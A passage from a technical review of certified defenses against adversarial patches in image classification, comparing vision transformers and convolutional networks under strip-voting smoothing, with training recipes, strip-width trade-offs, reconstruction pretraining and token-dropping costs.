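Jain and colleagues controlled for augmentation better than most of the occlusion tests did. They trained both kinds of network with the same basic augmentation, random crops and horizontal flips, so heavy augmentation cannot explain why their transformers did better. They also checked whether the way of hiding a tile mattered. A ViT-S that received black tiles was still much less biased than ResNet-50, although removing the tokens helped further. These results are good evidence that the architecture matters for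 networks not trained on masks.

Changing the color of the mask did not fix ResNet-50's bias. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average color, one random color per image and a random color for each pixel, with similar results. Blurring the hidden parts reduced the bias, but a blurred region still reveals some of its content. In a certified defense, that would let an adversarial patch influence strips that should be free of it.

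Training on masked images was more effective. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with a random half of the tiles missing from every training image. ResNet-50 could then lose many more tiles before its predictions changed, while ViT-S behaved almost as before. Base classifiers for strip voting get similar training, so missingness bias in ordinary networks probably exaggerates a ResNet's disadvantage in a certified defense.

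The bias still appears in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025), which shows eight masked photographs that vision transformers classify correctly when the masked tokens are dropped. ResNet-50 labels the panda a soccer ball, the corgi a doormat, and the brambling (a small bird) a crossword puzzle. These examples are illustrations without error rates, and ResNet-50 was already ten years old.

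### Repairing the mask inside a convolutional network

If the trouble lies in how convolutions process the mask, a better way of masking should help even without retraining. Balasubramanian and Feizi devised one, which they call layer masking. (Feizi is also one of the two inventors of derandomized smoothing.) The network carries a map of visible and hidden positions alongside the image features, and each layer works as follows:

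1. It sets all hidden positions to zero.
2. It fills the hidden positions next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeats this outwards until the filled margin is at least as wide as the filter.
3. It applies the filter as usual.
4. It marks an output position as visible if the filter covered at least one visible input position there.

At the end, the network averages only over positions marked as visible. Because the margin is filled, a filter at the border covers a gradual continuation of the picture instead of a sudden drop to black.

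An ordinary ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy when layer masking removed half of the image's tiles, while the same kind of network had scored 0.1% with black tiles in the test by Naseer and colleagues. So a convolutional network can make good use of the visible parts of a heavily masked image, and most of its drop in accuracy comes from the way people usually hide the other parts.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested which parts of the method do the work. They plotted accuracy against the share of the image that was missing and measured the area under the curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of masking. The figures below average over three ways of cutting up the image and three orders of removal:

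| Treatment of the hidden area in ResNet-50 | Area under the accuracy curve |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.388 |
| Grey | 0.440 |
| Layer masking, with zeros at the border | 0.450 |
| Layer masking in the first two residual blocks only | 0.510 |
| Full layer masking | 0.560 |

Without the filled margin, layer masking is hardly better than grey paint. The margin adds 0.11, nearly two thirds of the total gain over black, which supports the claim that convolutional networks react to the mask's edges. The reaction is also visible in the feature maps. When Balasubramanian and Feizi left out the margin, they found a bright line along the top edge of the hidden square after the first residual block. They suspect that edge-sensitive filters produce it.

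Layer masking would not invalidate a certificate. The margin contains only copies and averages of visible pixels, so the output does not depend on anything under the mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi mention patch defenses as a possible use, but their experiments concern explanations of a classifier's answers and do not measure certified accuracy.

Augmentation turned out to be even more powerful than layer masking when the missing tiles were random. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a second ResNet-50 whose training recipe included alterations that leave grey areas in the images. On random tiles, the results were:

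| How the experimenters hid the tiles | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.651 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.723 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.605 |

With plain black tiles, changing only the training raised the figure from 0.181 to 0.651. This casts doubt on the most dramatic occlusion result. Naseer and colleagues compared a DeiT-S trained with heavy augmentation to a ResNet-50 trained with none, so the gap between 70% and 0.1% reflects training as well as architecture.

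The transformers' advantage probably comes partly from their architecture, not from training recipes alone. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that DeiT models remained more robust than a ResNet with layer masking. Naseer and colleagues also tested DeiT models and a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, and the transformers again withstood occlusion better. The controlled training by Jain and colleagues also supports an effect of architecture.

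Augmentation can also teach a network to tolerate one mask but not another. EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on images with grey areas, scored 0.661 with random grey tiles but only 0.252 with black ones. A strip classifier should therefore use the same mask color in training and in deployment.

Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that augmentation is only a partial remedy, because a network may still predict the class from the shape of a mask. If the hidden area is shaped like a pair of sunglasses, the network can identify them from the outline alone. This is a problem for tools that hide whole objects, but much less of one for strip voting, where the masks are the same for every image and so carry no information about the class.

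### Comparing the two architectures on strips

To compare the two kinds of network directly, Salman and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained each for 30 more passes through the data, with everything but a random 19-pixel-wide strip of each image masked. Smoothing then used strips of the same width. The certified accuracies below are for patches that cover 2% of the image, and the undefended accuracies are for the ordinary version of each network, which takes the whole image as input.

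| Network | Undefended accuracy | Standard accuracy with smoothing | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 72.0% | 52.3% | 22.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 50.6% | 19.8% |
| ViT-S | 79.7% | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-B | 81.7% | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| WRN-101-2 | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% |

The transformer certifies more images in every pair, by 3.1, 13.3 and 10.2 percentage points. The transformers are also more accurate on single strips, by up to 12 points for ViT-S over ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, with strips 4 pixels wide and patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the transformers lead by 4.3, 4.8 and 5.6 points.

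Some of this advantage has nothing to do with strips, because the transformers also classify whole images better, with a lead of 2 to 4 points in undefended accuracy. In the two larger pairs, using strips widens the lead in standard accuracy to 12 and 8 points, as expected from the proposed mechanism. In the smallest pair, ViT-T's lead over ResNet-18 shrinks from 2.3 points on whole images to 1.6 with smoothing. ViT-T has fewer than half as many parameters as ResNet-18, which may hide some of its advantage, but if the architecture alone explained the large gaps in the other pairs, one would expect a larger effect here.

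The ResNet-50 result is odd in another way. It is 6 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on whole images but certifies fewer images when it reads strips, 18.3% against 19.8%. Both are convolutional networks, so the larger one should be at least as capable. Something went wrong in its training, and the largest of the three gaps between architectures involves this network.

### How training changes the ResNet-50 baseline

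Much of the explanation comes from Salman and colleagues, who found that ResNets trained on strips overfit badly, improving on the training images while getting worse on new ones. They addressed this with early stopping, which keeps a version of the network from before the decline. They report that early stopping raised the certified accuracy of Levine and Feizi's ResNet-50 against 2% patches from 14.0% to 18.3%. They describe the improvement as nearly 10%, but their tables show a gain of 4.3 percentage points. All their comparisons use the stronger, early-stopped baseline.

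The width of the training strips makes a bigger difference. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues trained and certified ResNet-50 and ViT-S on strips from 1 to 67 pixels wide. With 37-pixel strips, the certified accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 18% to 27%. No width improved ViT-S by more than 1.3 points over its result at 19 pixels. At its best width, ResNet-50 was 6 points behind ViT-S, less than half the gap in the main comparison.

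ResNet-50 benefits from wide strips mainly when it is trained on them. When Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 19-pixel strips and used 37-pixel strips only for the vote, its certified accuracy was 19.0%, barely higher than when it voted on 19-pixel strips. It seems that ResNet-50 learns poorly from very narrow strips, while ViT-S learns nearly as much from 19 pixels as from 37. This gives the transformer an advantage in learning, but it does not show that a well-trained ResNet is bad at recognizing what a strip contains.

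Chen and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on 19-pixel strips and reached 23.5% against 2% patches. The published figures for this baseline, with the same architecture, strip width and patch size, are therefore 14.0%, 18.3% and 23.5%. This 9.5-point spread is about as large as the gap between ViT-B and WRN-101-2. Chen and colleagues did not see the same benefit from wide strips. Their ResNet-50 did best at 25 pixels, with 24.7%, and fell to 21.9% at 37, so the best width probably depends on the rest of the training recipe.

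### A convolutional network that beats a transformer

Chen and colleagues also compared two larger networks. ResNeXt-101 is a residual network that divides the filters in each layer into parallel groups, and the version they used has 89 million parameters, against 86 million for ViT-B. With 19-pixel strips and 2% patches, ResNeXt-101 had a certified accuracy of 34.97% and a plain ViT-B only 28.71%. The two teams' results for 19-pixel strips compare as follows:

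| Network | Certified accuracy in Salman and colleagues | Certified accuracy in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 23.5% |
| ViT-S | 31.6% | 27.8% |
| WRN-101-2 | 28.1% | not tested |
| ResNeXt-101 | not tested | 35.0% |
| ViT-B | 38.3% | 28.7% |

ResNeXt-101 leads ViT-B in certified accuracy at more than one strip width. At 25 pixels it certifies 36.0% of the images and ViT-B certifies 31.1%, and at 37 pixels the figures are 36.7% and 31.9%. ResNeXt-101 also has higher standard accuracy at every width, although the difference at 37 pixels is only 0.2 points.

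Several differences in procedure could explain why the two teams' results for ViT-B are almost 10 points apart. Chen and colleagues trained for 120 passes through the data instead of 30, used a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights), and kept the voting threshold that Salman and colleagues left out. Neither team varied these settings one at a time, so their results don't show which mattered most.

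ResNet-50 scored 5 points higher with Chen and colleagues' procedure than with Salman and colleagues', while both transformers scored lower. Salman and colleagues may have undertrained their ResNets, or Chen and colleagues may not have achieved the best possible performance with their plain transformers. Chen and colleagues' ViT-B was less than a point better than their ViT-S, although it has almost four times as many parameters, whereas Salman and colleagues found a difference of nearly 7 points. This makes the second explanation plausible for ViT-B, but both could be true.

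Chen and colleagues used the plain ViT-B as a baseline for their own method, which trains the transformer in stages and confines attention to the strip. This method raised ViT-B's certified accuracy to 40.7%, well above that of ResNeXt-101, so a transformer still has the highest figure in either table. However, ResNeXt-101 did not get comparable special training. On CIFAR-10, the plain ViT-B beat ResNeXt-101 by 70.8% to 60.7% against 4 by 4 patches. The ImageNet result shows that a transformer is not automatically the better base classifier, but it does not establish that convolutional networks are generally as good.

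### What architecture, training and masking each account for

The masking method is the weakest explanation for the transformers' advantage, at least for networks trained on strips. Salman and colleagues compared transformers that process every token with transformers that drop the tokens of fully masked tiles, and accuracy on strips hardly changed on either ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Dropping tokens therefore cannot explain why their transformers beat their ResNets. Jain and colleagues did find a benefit from dropping tokens, but in transformers that had not been trained on masked images. A network trained on strips has already learned to discount black tiles.

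Something similar seems to hold for convolutional networks, based on figures from Balasubramanian and Feizi. Layer masking more than tripled the ordinary ResNet-50's score on random tiles, from 0.181 to 0.577. The ResNet-50 with augmentation scored slightly lower with layer masking (0.605) than with the tiles left black (0.651). A network that has learned to cope with black or grey areas may gain little from a method that hides them. Layer masking might therefore not add much to a ResNet trained on strips, but confirming this would require measuring certified accuracy.

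Training has a much larger effect. It raised ResNet-50 from 14% to 27%, including the effect of a change in strip width, and ViT-B from 28.7% to 38.3% between the two teams. Pretraining matters too. Kang and colleagues compared three ViT-B transformers with different training histories by hiding the 20 tiles in each image that contributed most to the correct answer. Average confidence in that answer fell by 0.20 in the network with ordinary supervised training and by 0.21 in the one trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. It fell by only 0.08 in the network trained by masked autoencoding, which teaches a network to reconstruct images from a small share of their tiles. That network may have started with lower confidence, leaving less room for a fall, but practice with missing tiles is an obvious possible explanation.

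The part of the advantage that comes from the architecture is harder to estimate. When ResNet-50 and ViT-S are each trained at their best width, the transformer leads by about 6 points in Salman and colleagues' experiments and about 4 points in Chen and colleagues'. A reasonable estimate of the transformer's advantage at this size is therefore 4 to 6 points, down from 13 in the original comparison. For networks the size of ViT-B, the evidence conflicts. The transformer is 10 points ahead of WRN-101-2 in one set of experiments and 6 points behind ResNeXt-101 in the other.

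Even the estimate of 4 to 6 points may partly reflect differences in training. Salman and colleagues started with DeiT transformers, which had been trained with heavy augmentation, and standard ResNets from the TorchVision library. Augmentation greatly affects ResNet-50's accuracy on masked images, so a ResNet first trained with similar augmentation might have closed more of the gap. The cleanest experiment would give both architectures the same pretraining and augmentation, tune the strip width and stopping point for each, and then count the images each one certifies.

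## Training the strip classifier and choosing the strip width

A vote certifies an image only if the base classifier labels most of its strips correctly, but a network trained on whole photographs has no training on strips. Salman and colleagues therefore take a trained image classifier and continue training it on strips, which is called fine-tuning. Later teams have tried to improve on this by training the network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

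### The fine-tuning recipe

For ImageNet, the recipe starts from a public DeiT checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights of a trained transformer. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Take 256 training images and randomly crop, rescale, flip and recolour each one.
2. Pick a random starting column for each image and set every pixel outside the 19-pixel strip to 0.
3. Let the network predict a label from each strip, and compare it with the label of the whole photograph.
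4. Adjust the weights slightly by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for moving weights in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment, stays at 0.001 throughout.

Thirty passes through ImageNet take about 150,000 training steps and show the network about 38 million strips. The mask has to be applied after the crop, because cropping rescales the image and would otherwise change the strip's width.

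A strip keeps the label of its photograph even if the object is outside the strip, so the network also learns which backgrounds go with which classes. Many of the background votes presumably come from this.

The CIFAR-10 recipe differs in a few details. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and falls by a factor of ten every ten epochs, and the only augmentation is a random horizontal flip. Salman and colleagues mask each image at its original size, leaving a strip 4 pixels wide, and then enlarge it sevenfold, so the network receives a strip 28 pixels wide. They again start from ImageNet checkpoints, because a vision transformer is hard to train from scratch on a dataset this small.

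In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi had trained for longer, making 60 passes over ImageNet and 350 over CIFAR-10. They also added "null" channels to mark the masked pixels, which raised the number of input channels from three to six. A public checkpoint takes three channels, so it would need a new first layer. A defender who sets masked pixels to zero instead can load the checkpoint unchanged.

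Training is fast for a certified defense. Levine and Feizi needed about 2.5 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10, while the interval method of Chiang and colleagues took 15.4 hours on the same GPU model. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues trained their smallest networks, ViT-T and ResNet-18, in a few hours, and WRN-101-2 in roughly two days on a single V100. They give no time for ViT-B, but it probably took well under two days because it is smaller than WRN-101-2 and much faster on strips.

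### Changing the strip width after training

The strips used in training and in the vote can have different widths. A transformer can process a wider strip without any change to its weights, and the certificate remains valid as long as Δ is calculated from the width used in the vote.

A wider strip makes each vote more reliable but also raises Δ. Against a 32-pixel patch, the winning class must lead by more than 100 votes at a strip width of 19 pixels, 112 at 25 and 136 at 37.

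Salman and colleagues measured the balance on ImageNet with networks that they had trained only on 19-pixel strips. The certified figures are for patches covering 2% of the image:

| Network | Standard accuracy at width 19 | At 25 | At 37 | Certified accuracy at width 19 | At 25 | At 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 52.3% | 53.7% | 55.6% | 22.9% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 65.1% | 67.1% | 31.6% | 31.9% | 30.7% |
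| ViT-B | 69.3% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 38.3% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| WRN-101-2 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 28.1% | 29.1% | 28.8% |

For ViT-B, widening the strip from 19 to 37 pixels adds 3.9 points of standard accuracy and leaves certified accuracy almost unchanged. The winning class's lead in votes must have grown about as fast as the lead required for certification. The gain in standard accuracy comes entirely from images without a certificate, as the share of test images that get the right label but no guarantee rises from 31% to 35%.

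A defender who cares about ordinary performance should therefore prefer the wider strips, although they require more computation. Wider strips also reduce the largest patch the defense can withstand. With a unanimous vote, that limit is 93 pixels for 19-pixel strips but only 75 pixels for 37-pixel strips.

The best strip width seems to depend little on the size of the patch. ViT-B has its highest certified accuracy at a width of 25 pixels for all three usual patch sizes, and Levine and Feizi likewise found on CIFAR-10 that one width was about right for a range of patch sizes. The defender may not know the patch size in advance, but can use one trained network for all these sizes.

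### Why CIFAR-10 punishes wide strips

On CIFAR-10, a wider strip soon becomes a bad bargain. Levine and Feizi trained a ResNet-18 at each of eleven widths and certified it against patches of 5 by 5 pixels. The figures below are for the version in which every strip votes for exactly one label. The last column applies the 2Δ rule to the 32 votes:

| Strip width in pixels | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Lead must exceed |
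|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 50.9% | 10 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 56.2% | 14 |
| 4 | 83.7% | 57.4% | 16 |
| 5 | 85.3% | 56.0% | 18 |
| 8 | 90.3% | 53.0% | 24 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 45.9% | 30 |

Salman and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network on 5-pixel strips and varied the width only in the vote. A width of 4 was best, and accuracy dropped steeply beyond it. They contrast this with ImageNet but do not explain the difference.

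A likely reason is that a pixel is a much larger share of a CIFAR-10 image, though this is an inference from the arithmetic and neither team tested it. Each extra pixel of strip width raises the required lead by two votes, which is 6% of the votes on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on ImageNet. With only two labels in contention, the winner needs all 32 votes at a width of 11.

The results on the two datasets look more alike when strip width is measured as a share of the image. Widths of 19 to 37 pixels on ImageNet correspond to about 2.7 to 5.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Between 3 and 5 pixels, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 also changes by little more than a point, while standard accuracy rises by 3.5 points. Certified accuracy falls steeply at larger widths, equivalent to 56 or 77 pixels on ImageNet.

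This may not be the whole explanation. Salman and colleagues trained and certified ViT-S on ImageNet with strips up to 67 pixels wide and found that certified accuracy was largely stable once the strips were wide enough. A 67-pixel strip corresponds to one of nearly 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, and at that width CIFAR-10 certified accuracy is already about 8 points below its peak. Seeing more of the image may help more on ImageNet because it has a thousand classes.

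### Learning to reconstruct what surrounds a strip

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the network only to predict the label. Chen and colleagues also train it to predict what the hidden parts of the image contain, an approach modeled on the training of language systems such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words. They argue that a network that can infer the surroundings of a strip has to extract more from the strip itself.

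A 19-pixel strip says very little about the far side of a photograph, so asking for the whole image at once would be too hard. Chen and colleagues instead reduce the visible part in three stages, a method they call progressive smoothed image modeling:

| Stage | Visible part of the image | Part to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | the whole image |
| 2 | a band covering 30% | 60%, centred on the band |
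| 3 | one strip of width b | 30%, centred on the strip |

The region to reconstruct includes the visible part. With 19-pixel strips, the region is about 1.7 times the size of the visible part in stage 1, 2 times in stage 2 and 3.5 times in stage 3, so the task becomes harder even as the region shrinks.

The network does not have to reproduce pixels. It predicts a target for each tile, which a separate, already trained network supplies. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of target:

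- A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that compresses images and restores them. Here it turns each tile into one entry from a fixed list of codes, and the transformer has to name the right code.
- In distillation, one network learns to imitate another. The target for each tile is the vector that an ordinary pretrained vision transformer produces for it, and the transformer has to come as close to that vector as it can.

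The quantity that training reduces, the loss, has two parts. With VAE targets it is

L = CE(l, Y) + λ · CE(Z_R, H_R)

CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when the network gives a high probability to the right answer. The first term compares the network's label scores l with the correct label Y, so the network is trained to classify throughout. The second compares its output tokens H_R with the targets Z_R, counting only the tiles in the region to reconstruct. With distillation, the second term is the distance ‖Z_R − H_R‖₂ instead. Chen and colleagues set the coefficient λ to 1,000 to balance the two terms' influence on the network's weights.

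On ImageNet, each stage lasts 30 passes through the data. Another 30 passes of fine-tuning follow, with attention confined to the strip. The resulting network is called ECViT, for "efficient certifiable ViT". Chen and colleagues train the plain transformers they use as baselines for the same total of 120 passes, so longer training cannot explain ECViT's advantage over the baselines.

### What the stages contribute

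To see whether all three stages are useful, Chen and colleagues also went straight to fine-tuning after the first stage or after the second, with the total number of passes held constant. The results for ViT-B with 19-pixel strips and 2% patches are:

| Stages before fine-tuning | Standard accuracy, VAE | Certified accuracy, VAE | Standard accuracy, distillation | Certified accuracy, distillation |
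|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 72.60% | 38.00% | 72.01% | 37.64% |
| Two | 73.30% | 39.69% | 72.78% | 39.01% |
| Three | 73.49% | 40.72% | 72.93% | 40.03% |

The two later stages together add 2.7 points of certified accuracy with VAE targets and 2.4 with distillation. They add less than one point of standard accuracy, so they mainly increase the winning class's lead on images that the network already classifies correctly. The kind of target matters little, with VAE targets slightly better at this width and distillation 0.1 points better at 25 pixels.

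The second of the three training stages improves accuracy less reliably on CIFAR-10. For the small transformer with 4-pixel strips, certified accuracy against 4 by 4 patches was 62.6% after one stage, 62.4% after two and 65.1% after three.

The plain ViT-B, which had neither the staged training nor the changed attention, certified 28.71% of the ImageNet images. The one-stage network already has 9.3 points of ECViT's 12-point advantage over it. But that network differs from the plain one in both training and attention, and no experiment changes one without the other, so how much each contributed is unknown. The training seems the more likely source, because confining attention to a strip has much the same effect on the computation as dropping the masked tokens, which hardly changed accuracy in the experiments of Salman and colleagues.

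The baseline itself is a bigger problem, because it is almost 10 points below the plain ViT-B of Salman and colleagues. The comparison looks different again for other networks and datasets. The ImageNet figures are for 19-pixel strips and 2% patches, and the CIFAR-10 figures for 4-pixel strips and 4 by 4 patches:

| Dataset and network | Plain transformer, Salman and colleagues | Plain transformer, Chen and colleagues | ECViT |
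|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-S | 31.6% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 38.3% | 28.7% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 63.8% | 51.8% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 67.6% | 70.8% | 76.4% |

ECViT's two largest gains over its own baseline, 12 and 13 points, come in the two cases where that baseline is about 10 points or more below the other team's. Compared with the better of the two plain transformers, ECViT gains 5.6 points for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, 2.4 for ViT-B on ImageNet and 1.3 for ViT-S on CIFAR-10. For ViT-S on ImageNet, it is 2.8 points worse than simple fine-tuning. Staged reconstruction probably helps the larger network, but only by a few points.

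### Starting from a masked autoencoder

The model can also learn reconstruction before fine-tuning, if it starts from a checkpoint pretrained on that task. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to reconstruct images from a small random subset of their tiles. The hidden tiles never enter the transformer, so it has already been trained on small numbers of tokens when fine-tuning begins.

*ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) replaced DeiT with such a checkpoint and otherwise followed the recipe of Salman and colleagues, with the same optimizer, learning rate, number of epochs and data augmentation. With 19-pixel strips, standard accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.4% and certified accuracy against 2% patches rose from 38.3% to 40.3%. These results nearly match ECViT's, with a quarter of the fine-tuning.

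This comparison is much better controlled than the one for ECViT because only the starting checkpoint differs. It does not quite prove that training with missing tiles caused the 2-point gain on strips. The MAE checkpoint also classifies whole images better than DeiT, at 83.7% against 81.9%, and that difference alone could explain the gain.

Better evidence comes from certified detection, a weaker guarantee under which a patch may change the answer, but only if the defense then raises a warning. For this, the defender hides one small area of the image at a time, in every possible position, and checks that the predicted label never changes. Li and colleagues did this without any fine-tuning on masks, so the differences come entirely from the checkpoints. The figures for the ordinary ViT-B are from earlier work that they cite:

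| Checkpoint | Accuracy on whole images | Certified detection, 3 × 3 tiles hidden | Certified detection, 8 × 8 tiles hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-B | 81.8% | 67.2% | 37.1% |
| DeiT | 81.9% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| MAE | 83.7% | 74.6% | 53.4% |

The MAE checkpoint tolerates missing parts of an image better than DeiT does. Its lead over DeiT grows from 1.8 points on whole images to 5.0 when a third of the image is missing. DeiT's lead over the ordinary ViT-B on incomplete images is even stronger evidence of a difference in tolerance, because the two are equally accurate on whole images. Li and colleagues attribute DeiT's lead to data augmentation.

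*CrossCert* (2024) reports a rerun of this comparison with another team's detection method. Against 2% patches, the MAE transformer reached 73.98%, while a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection, reached 66.21%. On whole images they were only one point apart. The two methods hide the tiles in slightly different ways, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 8 points.

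The MAE advantage is smaller for strip voting, where every network is fine-tuned on strips for 30 epochs. This fine-tuning probably gives DeiT much of the benefit that the MAE checkpoint starts with.

### Longer training, wider strips and larger models

Li and colleagues also doubled the fine-tuning to 60 passes, which raised certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.4%. The gap between 41.4% and the 38.3% reported by Salman and colleagues therefore reflects both a better checkpoint and twice the training. Nobody has reported DeiT's certified accuracy after 60 passes.

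With strips 37 pixels wide, the MAE network had a standard accuracy of 75.8% and a certified accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 73.2% and 38.2% for DeiT. MAE's advantage in standard accuracy is larger than at 19 pixels, but some of the difference may arise because Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each width, whereas the DeiT network was trained only on 19-pixel strips. ECViT was also trained separately for each width. Its standard accuracy rose from 73.5% at 19 pixels to 78.6% at 37, and its certified accuracy rose from 40.7% to 41.7%.

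A later strip-voting defense uses a different architecture, ViT-SRF, which was introduced in *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). This transformer computes attention only within small groups of tiles, such as a full-height column one or two tiles wide. *MRCert* (Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) uses ViT-SRF both for its own masking defense and for the strip-voting defense it compares against. The strip vote reaches 71.4% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches.

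That is nearly the same result as *ViP* reported four years earlier. With a transformer the size of ViT-B, three different methods have raised strip voting from 38% to between 41% and 42%. *ViP* started from an MAE checkpoint pretrained on scattered tiles, while ECViT started from an ordinary checkpoint and trained it to reconstruct the area around a strip. Neither paper combined MAE pretraining with strip reconstruction.

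Li and colleagues got better results with a larger network. They fine-tuned MAE-Large, which has over 300 million parameters, for the usual 30 epochs and, to save time, counted votes from only every fifth strip. They certified 45.4% of the images against 2% patches, compared with 39.6% for the base-sized MAE network under the same conditions, and standard accuracy was 4 percentage points higher.

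## Dropping masked tokens to cut the cost of each strip

Using every strip means running the base classifier 224 times per image, each time on a mostly black input. A residual network does as much computation per pixel on the black area as on the strip. Salman and colleagues remove the tokens of fully masked tiles before the attention layers, so their vision transformers skip most of the black area.

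### The algorithm

For each strip, the classifier goes through these steps:

1. Set every pixel outside the strip to zero and cut the image into its 14 × 14 tiles.
2. Turn each tile into a token, including the position code for its place in the grid.
3. Discard the token of every tile that lies entirely under the mask.
4. Run the remaining tokens and the class token through the attention blocks, and read a label from the class token.
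5. Add one vote to that label's count.

A strip spanning pixel columns 100 to 118 covers the last 12 pixel columns of one column of tiles (96 to 111) and the first 7 of the next (112 to 127). Each column of tiles has 14 tiles, so the model keeps 28 tokens and drops the other 168.

Each tile's position code has to reflect its place in the full image, so that the network still has each remaining tile's original location after dropping the masked ones. If the network dropped the masked tiles first and then numbered the rest from the left, a strip from the right edge of a photograph would get the codes of the left edge.

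### Why dropping tokens loses almost nothing

The token of a fully masked tile holds no information about the picture, but it still affects the calculation. Attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on masked tokens reduces the weight on visible ones. If the 168 masked tokens together receive 10% of the weight, removing them multiplies the weight of every visible token by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Such changes could add up over 12 blocks, but Salman and colleagues found that they hardly affect accuracy on strips.

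Ordinary image classification provides similar evidence. *PatchDropout*, a paper on more efficient training for vision transformers, removes a random share of the tokens from each training image, also after adding the position codes. Training on half the tokens lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points. The remaining tokens are scattered over the whole picture, which makes the task much easier than classifying an image from a single strip, but the result still confirms that a transformer can learn from incomplete sets of tokens.

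Dropping every tile that the mask touches would often leave the network with only the class token. A 19-pixel strip can start at any of 16 positions relative to the tile grid, and at 12 of them it contains no complete tile, only parts of two tile columns, both of which would be dropped.

The method keeps each edge tile but sets its masked pixels to zero. Without this masking, the network would receive 32 or 48 pixel columns instead of 19, and a patch outside the nominal strip could influence that strip's vote. A 32-pixel patch could then affect up to 66 strips instead of 50, which would invalidate certificates based on 50.

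### How many tokens remain

The number of tokens depends on how the strip lines up with the tiles. A 19-pixel strip touches two tile columns at 14 of the 16 possible alignments and three at the other two. The average is

(14 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 16 = 2.125

tile columns. For a strip of width b and tiles of width p, the general formula is (b + p − 1)/p, which here gives (19 + 15)/16. With 14 tiles in each column, about 30 of the 196 tile tokens remain.

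Salman and colleagues use a simpler formula in their analysis, hb/p², where h is the height of the image. It divides the area of the strip by the area of a tile and so leaves out the masked parts of the edge tiles. The difference is large for narrow strips:

| Strip width | Tile columns touched | Average number of tile tokens | hb/p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 or 3 | 29.8 | 16.6 |
| 25 | 2 or 3 | 35.0 | 21.9 |
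| 37 | 3 or 4 | 45.5 | 32.4 |

The simpler formula adequately describes how computation grows with image size, but at a strip width of 19 it overstates the saving from dropping tokens, giving a factor of almost 12 when the exact count gives 6.6.

### Where the computation goes

Let n be the number of tokens and d the number of entries in each. In every block, the network multiplies each token by three d × d matrices to get its query, key and value, and by a fourth to combine the results of attention. The fully connected layers expand each token to 4d entries and shrink it back, which costs as much as eight more such matrices. Together these operations take 12nd² multiplications. Comparing all queries with all keys takes n²d, and averaging the values takes n²d again, so the cost of a block is about

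12nd² + 2n²d

The second term grows with the square of the number of tokens, and its ratio to the first is n/(6d). For ViT-B on a whole image, n is 197 and d is 768, so the second term is only 4% as large as the first. Over 12 blocks, the formula gives 17.4 billion multiplications. *PatchDropout* reports 17.58 billion operations for the whole network, and most of the difference comes from turning tiles into tokens.

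A typical strip leaves 28 tile tokens and the class token, so n falls from 197 to 29. The first term, which is linear in n, shrinks by a factor of 6.8, and the second, which is quadratic, shrinks by a factor of 46. Total computation falls by a factor of only about 7 because the quadratic term accounts for so little of it at this image size.

Dropping tokens would save more on larger images. *PatchDropout* reports that keeping a quarter of the tokens cuts computation by a factor of 4.0 on images 224 pixels wide and by a factor of 5.6 on images 896 pixels wide, which have 3,136 tiles each.

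Dropping tokens also saves memory. In the *PatchDropout* experiments, training ViT-B on 20% of the tokens used 22% of the usual memory, so a GPU could hold a larger batch. Salman and colleagues found that dropping tokens made training ViTs on strips much faster than training ResNets on them.

### Timings on a GPU

Salman and colleagues timed their networks on an A100, a data-center GPU, with batches of 1,024 images. They averaged over 50 trials and excluded the time spent loading the images and moving them to the GPU.

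According to the published version of their paper, an undefended ViT-B takes 0.95 seconds to process such a batch. At that speed, processing 224 strips of every image would take 213 seconds. Token dropping reduced this to 31.5 seconds, which is 6.8 times faster and close to the speedup expected from the reduction in tokens. A single strip then takes about 0.14 milliseconds, compared with 0.93 milliseconds for a whole image.

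The times for wider strips follow an odd pattern:

| Network | Width 19 | Width 25 | Width 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 6.81 s | 6.82 s | 12.64 s |
| ViT-S | 14.00 s | 20.58 s | 20.61 s |
| ViT-B | 31.51 s | 31.52 s | 58.74 s |

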